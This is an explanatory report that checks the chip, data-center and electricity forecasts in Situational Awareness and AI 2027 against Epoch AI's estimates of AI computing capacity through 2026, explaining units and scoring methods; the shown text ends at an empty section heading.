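# AI data-center and computing-power forecasts in AI 2027 and Situational Awareness, compared with what was built by late 2026

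## The two forecasts and the units they use

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* forecast how quickly artificial intelligence will advance. Both estimate how many AI chips the world will have, how large the biggest data centers will grow and how much electricity they will need. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* as a long essay in June 2024. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, released *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both give years for their figures, so with 2026 nearly over, a good part of each forecast can be checked.

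Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* to persuade governments and investors. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes it as a 165-page argument that they needed to see how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive, and what was at stake if the United States fell behind. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The chapter with the data-center figures, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, also urges building the data centers in America, powered by natural gas if necessary. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that has held large stakes in power companies, though by 30 September 2026 it had sold its shares in the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and held options on them instead, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One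 Quarter* (Beren, 2026).

AI 2027 has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, and his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* anticipated a fair amount of what followed. The others are Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record; Thomas Larsen; Romeo Dean; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. AI 2027 tells a story, a few months at a time, about OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American developer is ahead. The team said it was aiming for predictive accuracy and not making recommendations. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it chose concrete numbers partly so that others could check them years later. Most of the numbers about chips and power come from a supplement by Dean, then a student at Harvard.

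Both forecasts discuss hardware at length because AI progress depends partly on computing power, or *compute*. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a training run is the computation that produces a model by tuning those numbers against huge amounts of data. More compute makes it possible to train a larger model on more data. In the first chapter of Situational Awareness, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner divides progress into compute, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", his term for tools and techniques that let a model use abilities it already has. His main evidence is the step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's models went from stringing together a few plausible sentences to passing high-school exams, and GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute as GPT-2. AI 2027 divides progress into compute and algorithms, and attributes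 about half of current progress to algorithms.

In both forecasts, the predicted abilities depend on more than compute. Aschenbrenner warned that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and that more compute might then improve models much less. The predicted abilities could therefore fail to appear even if the chips arrive on time, or could appear with fewer chips than forecast.

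### How the authors made their numbers

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extrapolated a trend reported by the research group Epoch AI. The compute used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is a factor of about 3.2, and two years of that growth make a factor of ten. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which public estimates put at some 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The newer H100 is two to three times as fast, so that cluster is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Each later row in his table multiplies that number by ten for every two years and adds a rough price and power draw. He assumed that the world's total spending on AI computing would grow more slowly, about doubling each year.

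The method has two weaknesses. First, Epoch AI recommends summarizing the recent trend as growth of 4 to 5 times a year, which compounds to between 256 and 625 times over four years, compared with Aschenbrenner's 100. Second, the trend describes the total computation in a training run, while his table describes the machine. A company can enlarge a training run by running the same machine for longer, so the two need not grow at the same pace.

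In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) started from chip production instead. He estimated that the performance of each chip would grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and the number produced by a factor of 1.65, so the world's supply of computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.25. He assumed that the leading company's share of that supply would also grow by half each year, which brings the company's growth to a factor of 3.4 a year. He then estimated what fraction the company would use for training and how much electricity it would all take. Each step multiplies the result of the one before, so an error in the chip supply estimate carries through to the estimated size of OpenBrain's models.

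Aschenbrenner captioned his tables "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations". He allowed that the money for his largest machine might buy half an order of magnitude more compute than he had listed, which is a full year of growth on his trend. He is also more cautious about timing in his text than in his table. The table places a machine a hundred times the size of GPT-4's in about 2026, while the first chapter calls that scale "very likely" by the end of 2027.

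Dean gave each section of his supplement a status label. He labeled the sections on chip production, who holds the chips, training runs, and power "uncertain but informed", and the section on how a company divides its chips among tasks a "best guess". He described the first two sections as relatively independent of the story, but warned in his summary that the ones on training runs and power depend far more on AI advancing as quickly as it does in the story.

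The main text of AI 2027 describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because it mostly extends straight-line trends. After 2026, AI begins to speed up AI research in the forecast, and progress departs from those trends. In a note from November 2025, the team wrote that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. At publication, Alexander had reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and that others on the team had later medians still. He suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures the team imagined would be slower.

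That caveat is about AGI. It is a much weaker excuse for errors in the 2025 and 2026 chip figures, because Dean built them from suppliers' plans and they hardly depend on how capable the models become.

### Units of computation and power

The smallest unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. This report uses FLOP for an amount of work and FLOP per second for speed. AI 2027 estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so one chip running constantly at that speed would need more than 600 years. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, however, and Dean assumed that companies get 30 to 40 percent of the peak speed. At 40 percent, 10,000 H100s would need about 58 days.

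Companies buy many kinds of AI chip, which differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Computing power can instead be measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same total peak processing speed. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 1,000 B200s equal about 2,500 H100e. Dean left out chips less than roughly a quarter as efficient as an H100, which excludes ordinary computer processors. The world stock is the total, in H100e, of all AI chips that are still usable. Dean assumed that a chip stays usable for about four years.

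H100e measures calculation speed and ignores memory. The H200 counts as one H100e because it calculates as fast as the H100, though it moves data to and from memory about a third faster. The faster memory matters little for training but a good deal for inference (running finished models for users), where memory often limits the chip's speed. A stock of chips can therefore be more or less useful than its H100e figure suggests.

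Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, about what 1,000 average homes use, according to Situational Awareness. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW is about 5 percent of average power generation in the United States and about half of France's.

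The two forecasts calculate percentages of US electricity differently. Situational Awareness divides by the electricity that American plants produce in a year, about 4,250 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is what 1 GW delivers in 1,000 hours). AI 2027 divides by the plants' total capacity, about 1,340 GW, which is what they would produce if they all ran at full power. Data centers drawing 10 GW all year would account for about 2 percent by the first measure and 0.7 percent by the second.

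Data-center power figures can also refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, while facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE) and is typically 1.2 to 1.4 at peak. A data center with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 needs 130 MW from its supply. Comparing one company's IT power with another's facility power can therefore show a 30 percent difference even when both have the same IT power.

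The forecasts also convert chips into watts differently. An H100 alone draws 700 watts. Aschenbrenner cited an estimate from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis of about 1,400 watts including its share of cooling, networking and storage, but he used a round 1,000 watts per H100e for every year. Dean expected newer chips to use less power for the same computation, and projected that the average would fall from 1,000 watts per H100e in 2024 to 700 in 2026. In 2026, 1 GW therefore equals a million H100e in Aschenbrenner's table and about 1.4 million at Dean's rate, so a forecast with the right number of gigawatts can still have the wrong number of chips.

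### From a chip order to working capacity

An AI data center is one or more large buildings full of metal racks. Each rack holds servers, each server holds a few AI chips, and cables connect them so that thousands of chips can constantly exchange results and work like one computer. The investment firm Activant Capital estimates that racks with AI chips draw about three times as much power as ordinary ones, so much that operators have to cool them with liquid instead of air. The cooling plant is outside, as is the substation that steps down high-voltage electricity from the grid. Some sites also have on-site generation, usually from gas. Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips account for only about half the total cost.

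TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese chip manufacturer, first makes an AI chip's processor on a silicon wafer. Advanced packaging, a separate step, then joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory, which come mostly from the South Korean firm SK Hynix. Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, which the data-center operator installs, connects and tests. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit world production of AI chips more than the supply of processors would.

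Before the chips can run, someone must also secure land, permits, a building and, above all, power. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that a buyer might wait a year for chips and much longer for the rest. He estimated that a modern gas plant takes about two years to build and a large nuclear plant takes a decade. If the building is late, finished chips sit unused, and the number of chips sold exceeds the number in use.

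Announcements are even further ahead of operating capacity, which is the power, or the number of chips, that a site can use today. For example, Lordstown, Ohio, is a listed site for Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, and Epoch AI projects up to 0.3 GW there. Its current capacity is zero. A satellite image from February 2026 showed some cleared land and no large data center under construction.

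### Cluster, site and fleet

A training cluster is a set of chips connected closely enough to work on one training run. A site is a single location, which can include several buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (roughly within 10 kilometers) and share an operator or hardware owner, even if they aren't networked together. The Lighthouse project in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is one site, with 902 MW planned across four buildings, according to Lockwood. A fleet is all the computing power one company can use, wherever it is located.

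A company's largest cluster can be much smaller than its fleet. Dean estimated that OpenAI was renting about 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and that its largest cluster had about 100,000. Meta had bought 350,000 H100s by the time of Aschenbrenner's essay but kept only about 45,000 in its largest training clusters, and it used most of the others to run finished products. A cluster can also span several sites. Dean thought that companies might spread their largest training runs over two or three data centers. Aschenbrenner called this a key uncertainty, since power is much easier to find in many small amounts than in one large one.

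Fleets also overlap, because the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it. Most of OpenAI's chips in 2024 belonged to Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers (others include Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle). Dean therefore counted chips separately by owner and by user, and adding a figure from one count to a figure from the other will count some chips twice.

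Aschenbrenner's best-known table forecasts the power of single training clusters, and its figure for 2026 is 1 GW. AI 2027 forecasts 6 GW for OpenBrain in the same year, but that figure covers the company's whole fleet of data centers. Both figures would be correct for a company with six 1 GW data centers, one of them a single training cluster.

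## The predictions, line by line, and how to score them

The table below lists the forecasts of chips, computing power and electricity for 2024 to 2028 that outsiders have some chance of checking, including the 1 GW cluster and the 6 GW fleet. It leaves out financial forecasts and Dean's figures for 2024, which were estimates of the past because he published them in April 2025.

Aschenbrenner's numbers come from two tables in the *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* chapter of Situational Awareness. One covers the largest training cluster and the other total world investment in AI, and both skip odd-numbered years. The numbers in AI 2027 are more scattered. Some are in Dean's supplement, but some of the most quotable are in notes to the story or in a panel beside it that lists key metrics for 2026.

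| Quantity | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster, H100e | 100,000 | – | 1 million | – | 10 million | Situational Awareness, cluster table |
| Largest training cluster, power | 100 MW | – | 1 GW | – | 10 GW | Situational Awareness, cluster table |
| AI chips shipped in the year, H100e | 5–10 million | – | tens of millions | – | 100 million | Situational Awareness, investment table |
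| AI power as a share of US electricity production | 1–2% | – | 5% | – | 20% | Situational Awareness, investment table |
| World stock at year-end, H100e | – | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million | – | Dean, production table |
| AI chips produced in the year, H100e | – | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million | – | Dean, production table |
| World AI power | – | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW | – | Dean, production table |
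| World AI power, second version | – | – | 38 GW | 60 GW | – | AI 2027, 2026 panel; Dean, summary |
| US AI power | – | over 5 GW added | 33 GW | 50 GW | – | AI 2027, note and 2026 panel; Dean, summary |
| OpenBrain's fleet, H100e | – | 2.5 million (late in the year) | at least double | 15–20 million | – | AI 2027, late-2025 note; Dean, summary |
| OpenBrain's average fleet, H100e | – | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million (first quarter) to 15 million (fourth) | – | Dean, usage table |
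| OpenBrain's power | – | 2 GW | 6 GW | 10 GW | – | AI 2027, note and 2026 panel; Dean, summary |
| Training runs, FLOP | – | 10²⁷ (by May) | 4 × 10²⁷ (by February) | 2 × 10²⁸ (by March) | – | Dean, training-run table |
| H100e added by owner | – | Microsoft 2.4 million, Amazon 2.2, Google 2.2, Meta 1.6, xAI 1.3 | – | – | – | Dean, spending table |
| China's stock, H100e | – | 1.5 million (mid-year) | 3 million (mid-year) | – | – | AI 2027, mid-2026 note |
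| China's largest site | – | – | – | 2 million H100e, 2 GW (February) | – | AI 2027, February 2027 note |

Aschenbrenner's table covers AI investment worldwide, so its electricity percentages compare the power used by the world's AI chips with US production. Five percent of 4,250 terawatt-hours is about 212 terawatt-hours a year, or a constant 24 GW. The percentages also match a single year's chip shipments at 1,000 watts per H100e. For example, 100 million H100e in 2028 would draw 100 GW, about a fifth of US production. He may therefore have left out older chips that would still be running. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside evaluation of the essay, sensibly grades such claims by the meaning a careful reader would have taken away in 2024. That reader would have understood 5 percent to cover all AI computing, so the figure to score is 24 GW for all AI chips in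 use combined.

The training-run figures come from multiplying several other forecasts. For Agent-1, the model that OpenBrain trains from July 2025 to February 2026, Dean took a world stock of 18 million H100e and assumed that the leading company has 9 percent of it and uses 40 percent of its share for training. That is about 650,000 H100e, which would produce 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP over eight months at 30 percent of peak speed. The total includes post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a finished text predictor to reason and carry out tasks. Dean expected post-training to take half of all training compute in 2025 and 60 percent in 2026, so these figures are not comparable with estimates that cover only a real model's initial training.

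### Turning a gap into months

If a forecaster predicts 10 GW and companies build 5 GW, the forecast is off by half. How bad that is depends on how fast the forecaster expected the quantity to grow. The gap converts to time like this:

months = 12 × ln(actual / predicted) / ln(assumed yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns repeated multiplication into addition. The top of the fraction is the gap and the bottom is one year's growth, so the result is the gap in years. A positive result means reality is ahead of the forecast, and a negative one means it is behind.

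The forecast quantities grow at different rates, so the same shortfall means a different delay for each. Aschenbrenner's largest cluster grows by a factor of 3.16 a year. Dean's world stock grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, the leading company's fleet by 3.4 and world AI power by roughly 2. His training runs grow twentyfold in the 22 months between the end of Agent-0's training and the end of Agent-2's, or about fivefold a year. A result at half the forecast level is therefore five months late for training runs, seven for the largest cluster, ten for the world stock and a year for world power.

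The formula gives the date at which the forecaster's curve passes through today's value. It does not predict how long real clusters will take to reach the predicted size. A cluster at half its predicted size is seven months late by Aschenbrenner's growth rate, but if real clusters only double each year, it will need twelve months to reach that size.

The world stock at the end of 2025 makes a good worked example. Dean forecast 18 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold roughly 20 million by then. Taking 20.2 million, the ratio of actual to predicted is 1.122, and its logarithm is 0.115. The logarithm of 2.25 is 0.811. Twelve times 0.115 divided by 0.811 is 1.7, so the world was a little under two months early. (With exactly 20 million it comes to 1.6.)

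But a chip that has been sold is not necessarily running. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. Sellers such as Nvidia may also record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, which lengthens the delay between sale and operation. Epoch AI estimates that a delay of one quarter would leave about 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, and a delay of two quarters about 12 million. The result would then change from 1.7 months early to 1.7 months late with a one-quarter delay, or six months late with a two-quarter delay.

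Sales are the fairer test of Dean's number, because he calculated his stock from chips produced and shipped and made no visible allowance for installation. He assumed 2 million H100e from before 2023 and production of 2, 5 and 11 million in the next three years, for a total of 20 million. His stock is 2 million lower, presumably because he retired old chips after about four years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, so the 20 million total is the comparable figure. It matches Epoch's count almost exactly, and more closely than his stock does.

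None of these results is precise to the month. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips have a 90 percent range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and an error of that size in the total would move the result by six months. The total is probably more accurate, since errors in separate estimates partly cancel and Nvidia, the largest seller, is also the best documented. It is therefore fairer to score the forecast as "on time" than as "1.7 months early."

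Dean's close match also seems to come from two offsetting errors, a starting estimate that was too high and a growth forecast that was too low. He thought that the world already had 8.5 million H100e and that the stock would roughly double. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies a start of about 6.7 million, although its early counts omit some manufacturers and may be low.

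### Where AI 2027 disagrees with itself

For 2026, Dean's supplement puts the world's AI data centers at 29 GW, while the panel beside the story shows 38 GW. At the 700 watts per H100e that Dean lists in the same table, 40 million H100e would need 28 GW, which is close to the lower figure. The higher figure works out to 950 watts each. It probably came from a different method described in Dean's last section, where he estimates the leading company's power from the chips it uses and then scales up to the world.

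OpenBrain's 6 GW seems to rest on the same higher wattage of 950 watts per H100e. At that wattage, 6 GW would power 6.3 million H100e, between the supplement's average of 4 million for 2026 and 7 million for early 2027. At 700 watts it would power 8.6 million, more than even the supplement's early 2027 figure. So the story and the supplement assume roughly the same number of chips but different amounts of power per chip.

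The 29 GW figure is the better one to score. It belongs with the forecast of 40 million H100e, so if it turns out wrong, readers can tell whether the error came from the chip count or the power estimate. It also comes from the part of the supplement that Dean considered least dependent on the story. The two figures are about five months apart, which matters if the actual capacity falls between them. OpenBrain's 6 GW has no competing figure, so it can be scored as published.

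AI 2027 puts US AI power at 33 GW in 2026, or 2.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. That is more than the 29 GW worldwide figure, so the two can't be used together. The 33 GW is 87 percent of the 38 GW worldwide figure, and the same share of 29 GW would be 25 GW, or 1.9 percent of US capacity. The 33 GW is the one to score because it is the only US figure AI 2027 gives for that year, but it includes the same extra five months as the 38 GW.

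OpenBrain's fleet has a similar problem. Its 2.5 million H100e in late 2025 would be 14 percent of that year's world stock, but the supplement gives the leading company 9 percent, or 1.6 million. Other figures in the supplement also support the smaller fleet. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024, which would grow to 1.6 million in a year if multiplied by 3.4. The supplement's average of 1 million over 2025 would mean a little under 2 million by December. Dean gives the leader 14 percent for the following training period, which starts in April 2026, so the story's figure may combine that later share with the 2025 stock.

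The story's 2.5 million is the figure to score here, because it is stated plainly for a particular time, comes with a matching 2 GW, and is what most readers saw. The supplement's 1.6 million comes from multiplying two averages. The gap between the two figures is about four months, which can change the verdict. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is nearly four months late by the story's figure and slightly early by the supplement's.

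AI 2027 also has smaller inconsistencies. It describes a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP as a thousand times GPT-4's, but its own estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, makes it 500 times. The 10²⁸ figure is what OpenBrain could reach by giving its entire 2.5 million H100e to one model for 150 days, not a forecast of a run that happens. OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 in the story but in February 2026 in the supplement. February is the date to score because Dean used it to calculate the size of the run.

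### Choices that can reverse a verdict

Both forecasts are for facility power, since their watts per H100e include cooling and other overheads. If a site needs exactly 1 GW and has a PUE of 1.3, its IT power is about 770 MW. Someone who compared that figure with Aschenbrenner's forecast would call an on-time site almost three months late. For world power, which grows more slowly, the same mistake would make on-time growth look almost five months late. Epoch AI publishes totals of the chips' own rated power and warns that a data center draws roughly twice as much, so using those totals would make on-time growth look about a year late.

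Peak and average power are also easy to confuse. AI 2027's gigawatts are peaks, while energy statistics usually report the electricity used over a year. If the world's AI data centers had a peak of 29 GW, as Dean predicted, and averaged 70 percent of it, they would use about 178 terawatt-hours in a year. Dividing that by the hours in a year gives 20 GW, so construction would seem six months behind the forecast even though it matched the forecast exactly. The 70 percent is only an illustration, but the true average is certainly below the peak. Aschenbrenner's 5 percent needs no conversion because he stated it as a share of annual production.

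The right comparison for OpenBrain's 2.5 million H100e is a company's whole fleet. AI 2027 calls this hardware "the biggest datacenters the world has ever seen", and a note explains that it is a network of campuses across the country, joined by enough fiber-optic cable to work almost as one. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* puts the record for a single site far lower, at 100,000 H100e in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. Measured against any one of those sites, the OpenBrain forecast would look more than a year late.

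Companies rarely disclose which chips they use for which training run, so the largest single site is the best available stand-in for the training clusters Aschenbrenner predicted. Some of that site's chips may be running finished models, though, and the training run may also use chips at other sites.

The last difficulty is deciding which date "~2026" refers to. Aschenbrenner's two-year steps start from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, so read strictly, it means August 2026. On his trend, a cluster on course for 1 GW in December would have had only about 680 MW in August, so the same cluster could pass or fail depending on the date. Because the "~" makes the date approximate, a cluster that reaches 1 GW at any time in 2026 meets the forecast, and August is the natural point from which to count months early or late.

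Dean's stock figures are for the end of each year, and the 2026 panel accompanies the story's late-2026 chapter, so both should be compared with December measurements. Earlier measurements need an adjusted target. For example, a count of chips sold by the end of September 2026 should be compared with about 33 million H100e, because Dean's curve doesn't reach 40 million until the end of December.

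The choice of growth rate matters less. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Using that rate instead of Dean's 2.25 changes the 2025 result from 1.7 months early to 1.4 months early.

### What the authors and others concluded

In February 2026, the AI 2027 team graded its own predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so a quantity that was three months behind the story in December had covered six months of the story in about nine months, a pace of two thirds. Overall, the team estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

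Compute growth did better than that, and the team judged it "mostly on pace", with the largest training run as a possible exception. The team's best guess was that no leading company had completed a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was very uncertain about this, because companies disclose so little about training that a larger run could have gone unnoticed.

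The team's averaging method is open to objection. Seven of the 15 predictions it graded concern compute, and weighting all 15 equally gives a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The team instead averaged within categories first, so compute counted as one category among several, which lowered the result to between 58 and 66 percent. This could look like playing down the part of the forecast that did best. The team replies that compute is less central to how fast AI is progressing, since most of its uncertainty is about what abilities a given amount of compute will produce, and it can track those abilities directly.

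A reader's comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives some background to that reply by quoting Scott Alexander's review of two older forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, but they assumed algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 200 percent. The team's weighting therefore makes sense for its own purpose, but the 65 percent figure is of little use for judging the predictions about chips and power, for which the separate compute result is the relevant one.

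A pace also depends on the estimated starting value. The team's measure of how much AI speeds up AI research scored poorly mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate for early 2025. Compute has the same problem. Its pace in 2025 was about 1.15 if the world stock grew from Dean's 8.5 million H100e to 20.2 million, but nearly 1.5 if one compares only the growth rates, Epoch AI's threefold against Dean's 2.1-fold. The months formula avoids this problem because it uses only the final values.

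*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates the growth of compute "on track" and finds that investment has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. The compute rating is only approximate, because it relies on a June 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle, who found the pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude, or a year's growth, above or below the trend line. The rating also covers effective compute, which combines hardware with better algorithms, so it does not test whether anyone has built a cluster of a million H100e.

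## How much AI computing power the world has

By the middle of 2026, chip companies had sold AI chips equal to about 31 million H100s. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 works out to about 27 million for that date. He expected 40 million by the end of December, and sales have probably already passed that. The world stock is therefore a month or two ahead of the forecast.

### The supply model in AI 2027

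Dean multiplied two growth rates. One was for chip efficiency, meaning calculation speed for a given area of processor, which he expected to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year. That was Epoch AI's historical trend, and he checked it against Nvidia's plans. Dean projected that Rubin, the generation after the B200, would be 6 times as fast as an H100. But a Rubin chip would also have about 2.4 times the processor area, so speed for the same area would rise only 2.5-fold over three years, or by a factor of 1.35 a year.

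The other rate is chip production, which he measured as the total area of finished chips, in units of one H100. He expected it to grow 1.65-fold a year. Production needs processor wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory beside the processor), and is limited by whichever is scarcest.

Dean expected packaging and memory to be the scarce inputs. TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, but it planned growth of only 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean thought it would beat that plan and double capacity every year. He then divided by 1.2, because newer packages are harder to make and more of them fail, to get roughly 1.65. He reasoned almost identically about memory. Production lines had grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and SK Hynix forecast 1.6-fold growth in demand. Dean again assumed a doubling and divided by 1.2, this time because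 manufacturers were moving from stacks of 8 memory layers to 12 and 16.

Wafers looked plentiful, since AI chips had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023 and some of those lines reportedly ran at as little as 70 percent of capacity. Dean calculated that AI chips would need no more than about 40 percent of the lines by 2027, even if their production doubled every year. He expected a wafer shortage to slow production growth only after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

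Dean's yearly figures depart slightly from his overall growth factor of 2.25. For 2026 he assumed 16 million H100-sized chips, each 1.64 times as efficient as an H100, which makes 26 million H100e (he lists 25 million). For 2027 he assumed 25 million chips, each 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, which makes 60 million H100e. The efficiency trend alone would give 2.2 times. Dean added the rest because he expected leading AI companies to automate the design of specialized chips in 2027, the first year in which the story's fast AI progress affects the chip supply.

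Aschenbrenner's shipment figures are much less precise. His "tens of millions" for 2026 could mean 20 million or 90 million. Growth at a constant rate from his 5 to 10 million in 2024 to his 100 million in 2028 would put 2026 at 22 to 32 million, so his forecast was about the same as Dean's 25 million.

### How Epoch AI counts the chips

There is no official count of the world's AI chips. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but only occasionally says how many chips it has sold, and Google uses most of its chips itself. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of chips from financial figures.

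For Nvidia, it divides the revenue from computing chips among the models, using what executives tell investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, about $23 billion in sales of the B300, a newer version of the B200, at about $43,000 each comes to about 540,000 chips. Each counts as 2.5 H100e, so they add almost 1.4 million H100e to the world stock.

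How revenue divides among chip models matters because a dollar buys much more computing power with some models than with others. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, chips that Nvidia made specially for China brought in around 15 percent of its sales while their export was legal. One of them, the H20, costs about half as much as an H100 but counts as only 0.15 H100e. Treating H20 revenue as H100 sales would therefore overstate the computing power sold more than threefold.

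Broadcom supplies Google's chips, called TPUs, to Google, so Epoch AI bases its TPU estimate on Broadcom's revenue and on assumptions about Broadcom's profit margin and the mix of TPU generations. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. It has no revenue model for Huawei and warns readers not to take the Huawei error ranges too literally.

The uncertainty varies greatly from chip to chip. Epoch AI estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that the B300 contributed between 1.16 and 1.61 million H100e in that quarter. For Google's newest TPU, the range was 56,000 to 183,000 H100e. Because Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, the total is known much more precisely than the smaller contributions to it.

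Epoch AI has also made some large corrections, which its *Changelog* records. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36 percent, after experts suggested that Google had moved to newer generations sooner than it had assumed. In March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, because Amazon had disclosed some volumes. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of the computing power of an H100, so the cut removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, or about 4 percent of the world total. Large errors are harder to make for Nvidia, because it has said how many H100s and H200s it shipped. When Epoch AI fixed a mistake in its Nvidia prices, its model estimated more of these chips than Nvidia had reported, so Epoch AI adjusted the prices until the numbers agreed.

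Dean and Epoch AI define an H100e slightly differently. Epoch AI compares how many 8-bit calculations chips can do per second, while Dean multiplies the number of calculations per second by the number of bits in each. Most chips do half as many calculations per second when the numbers are twice as long, so the two definitions usually give the same result.

### Sales and stock since 2023

The table compares Dean's forecasts with estimates from Epoch AI's data, all in millions of H100e. The forecast stock for mid-2026 is the point on Dean's curve halfway between his year-end figures.

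| Period | Production, forecast | Sales, estimated | Stock at end, forecast | All chips sold by end, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 11 | about 13 | 18 | about 20 |
| First half of 2026 | – | about 11 | 27 | about 31 |
| All of 2026 | 25 | 22 to 28 (projected) | 40 | 42 to 48 (projected) |

The estimates for 2023 and 2024 are sums of the chip-by-chip figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Before 2024, they include only Nvidia and Google chips, so the earliest totals are too low. The later cut to the Trainium2 estimate would lower the total for the end of 2024 to about 6.7 million.

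Quarterly sales rose from 0.9 million H100e at the start of 2024 to 1.9 million at the end of that year. In 2025 they were 2.7 million in the first quarter, 3.0 million in the second, 3.9 million in the third and about 4 million in the fourth.

The best starting point for estimating 2026 sales is Li's estimate, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Companies had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, which implies a total of about 31 million by mid-2026. Subtracting the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 leaves 11 million for the first half of 2026, or an average of 5.5 million a quarter. Because the 12 million and the 2.6 are both rounded, the 31 million could easily be 2 million higher or lower.

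Sales and stock grow at different rates, but people often confuse the two. The stock's yearly growth factor is 1 plus the year's sales divided by the stock at the start of the year. In 2025, companies sold about 13.3 million H100e, adding to an existing stock of 6.7 million, so the stock tripled. Sales grew less, by a factor of 2.7 according to Epoch AI. After a boom, the stock can grow faster than sales for a few years because the existing stock is small compared with each year's sales. As the stock gets larger, its growth rate falls toward that of sales.

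In a January 2026 headline, Epoch AI described total computing capacity as growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 percent range, 2.7 to 4.1), but it calculated that rate by fitting a trend to quarterly sales rather than to total capacity. That period includes 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Josh You reported that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The recent rate is still faster than Dean's 2.25-fold a year, and over two years the difference adds up to about 23 percent more chips.

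Growth may have slowed further. The estimated 11 million H100e for the first half of 2026 is only about twice the figure for the first half of 2025. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown could be temporary while buyers wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### Scoring the forecasts

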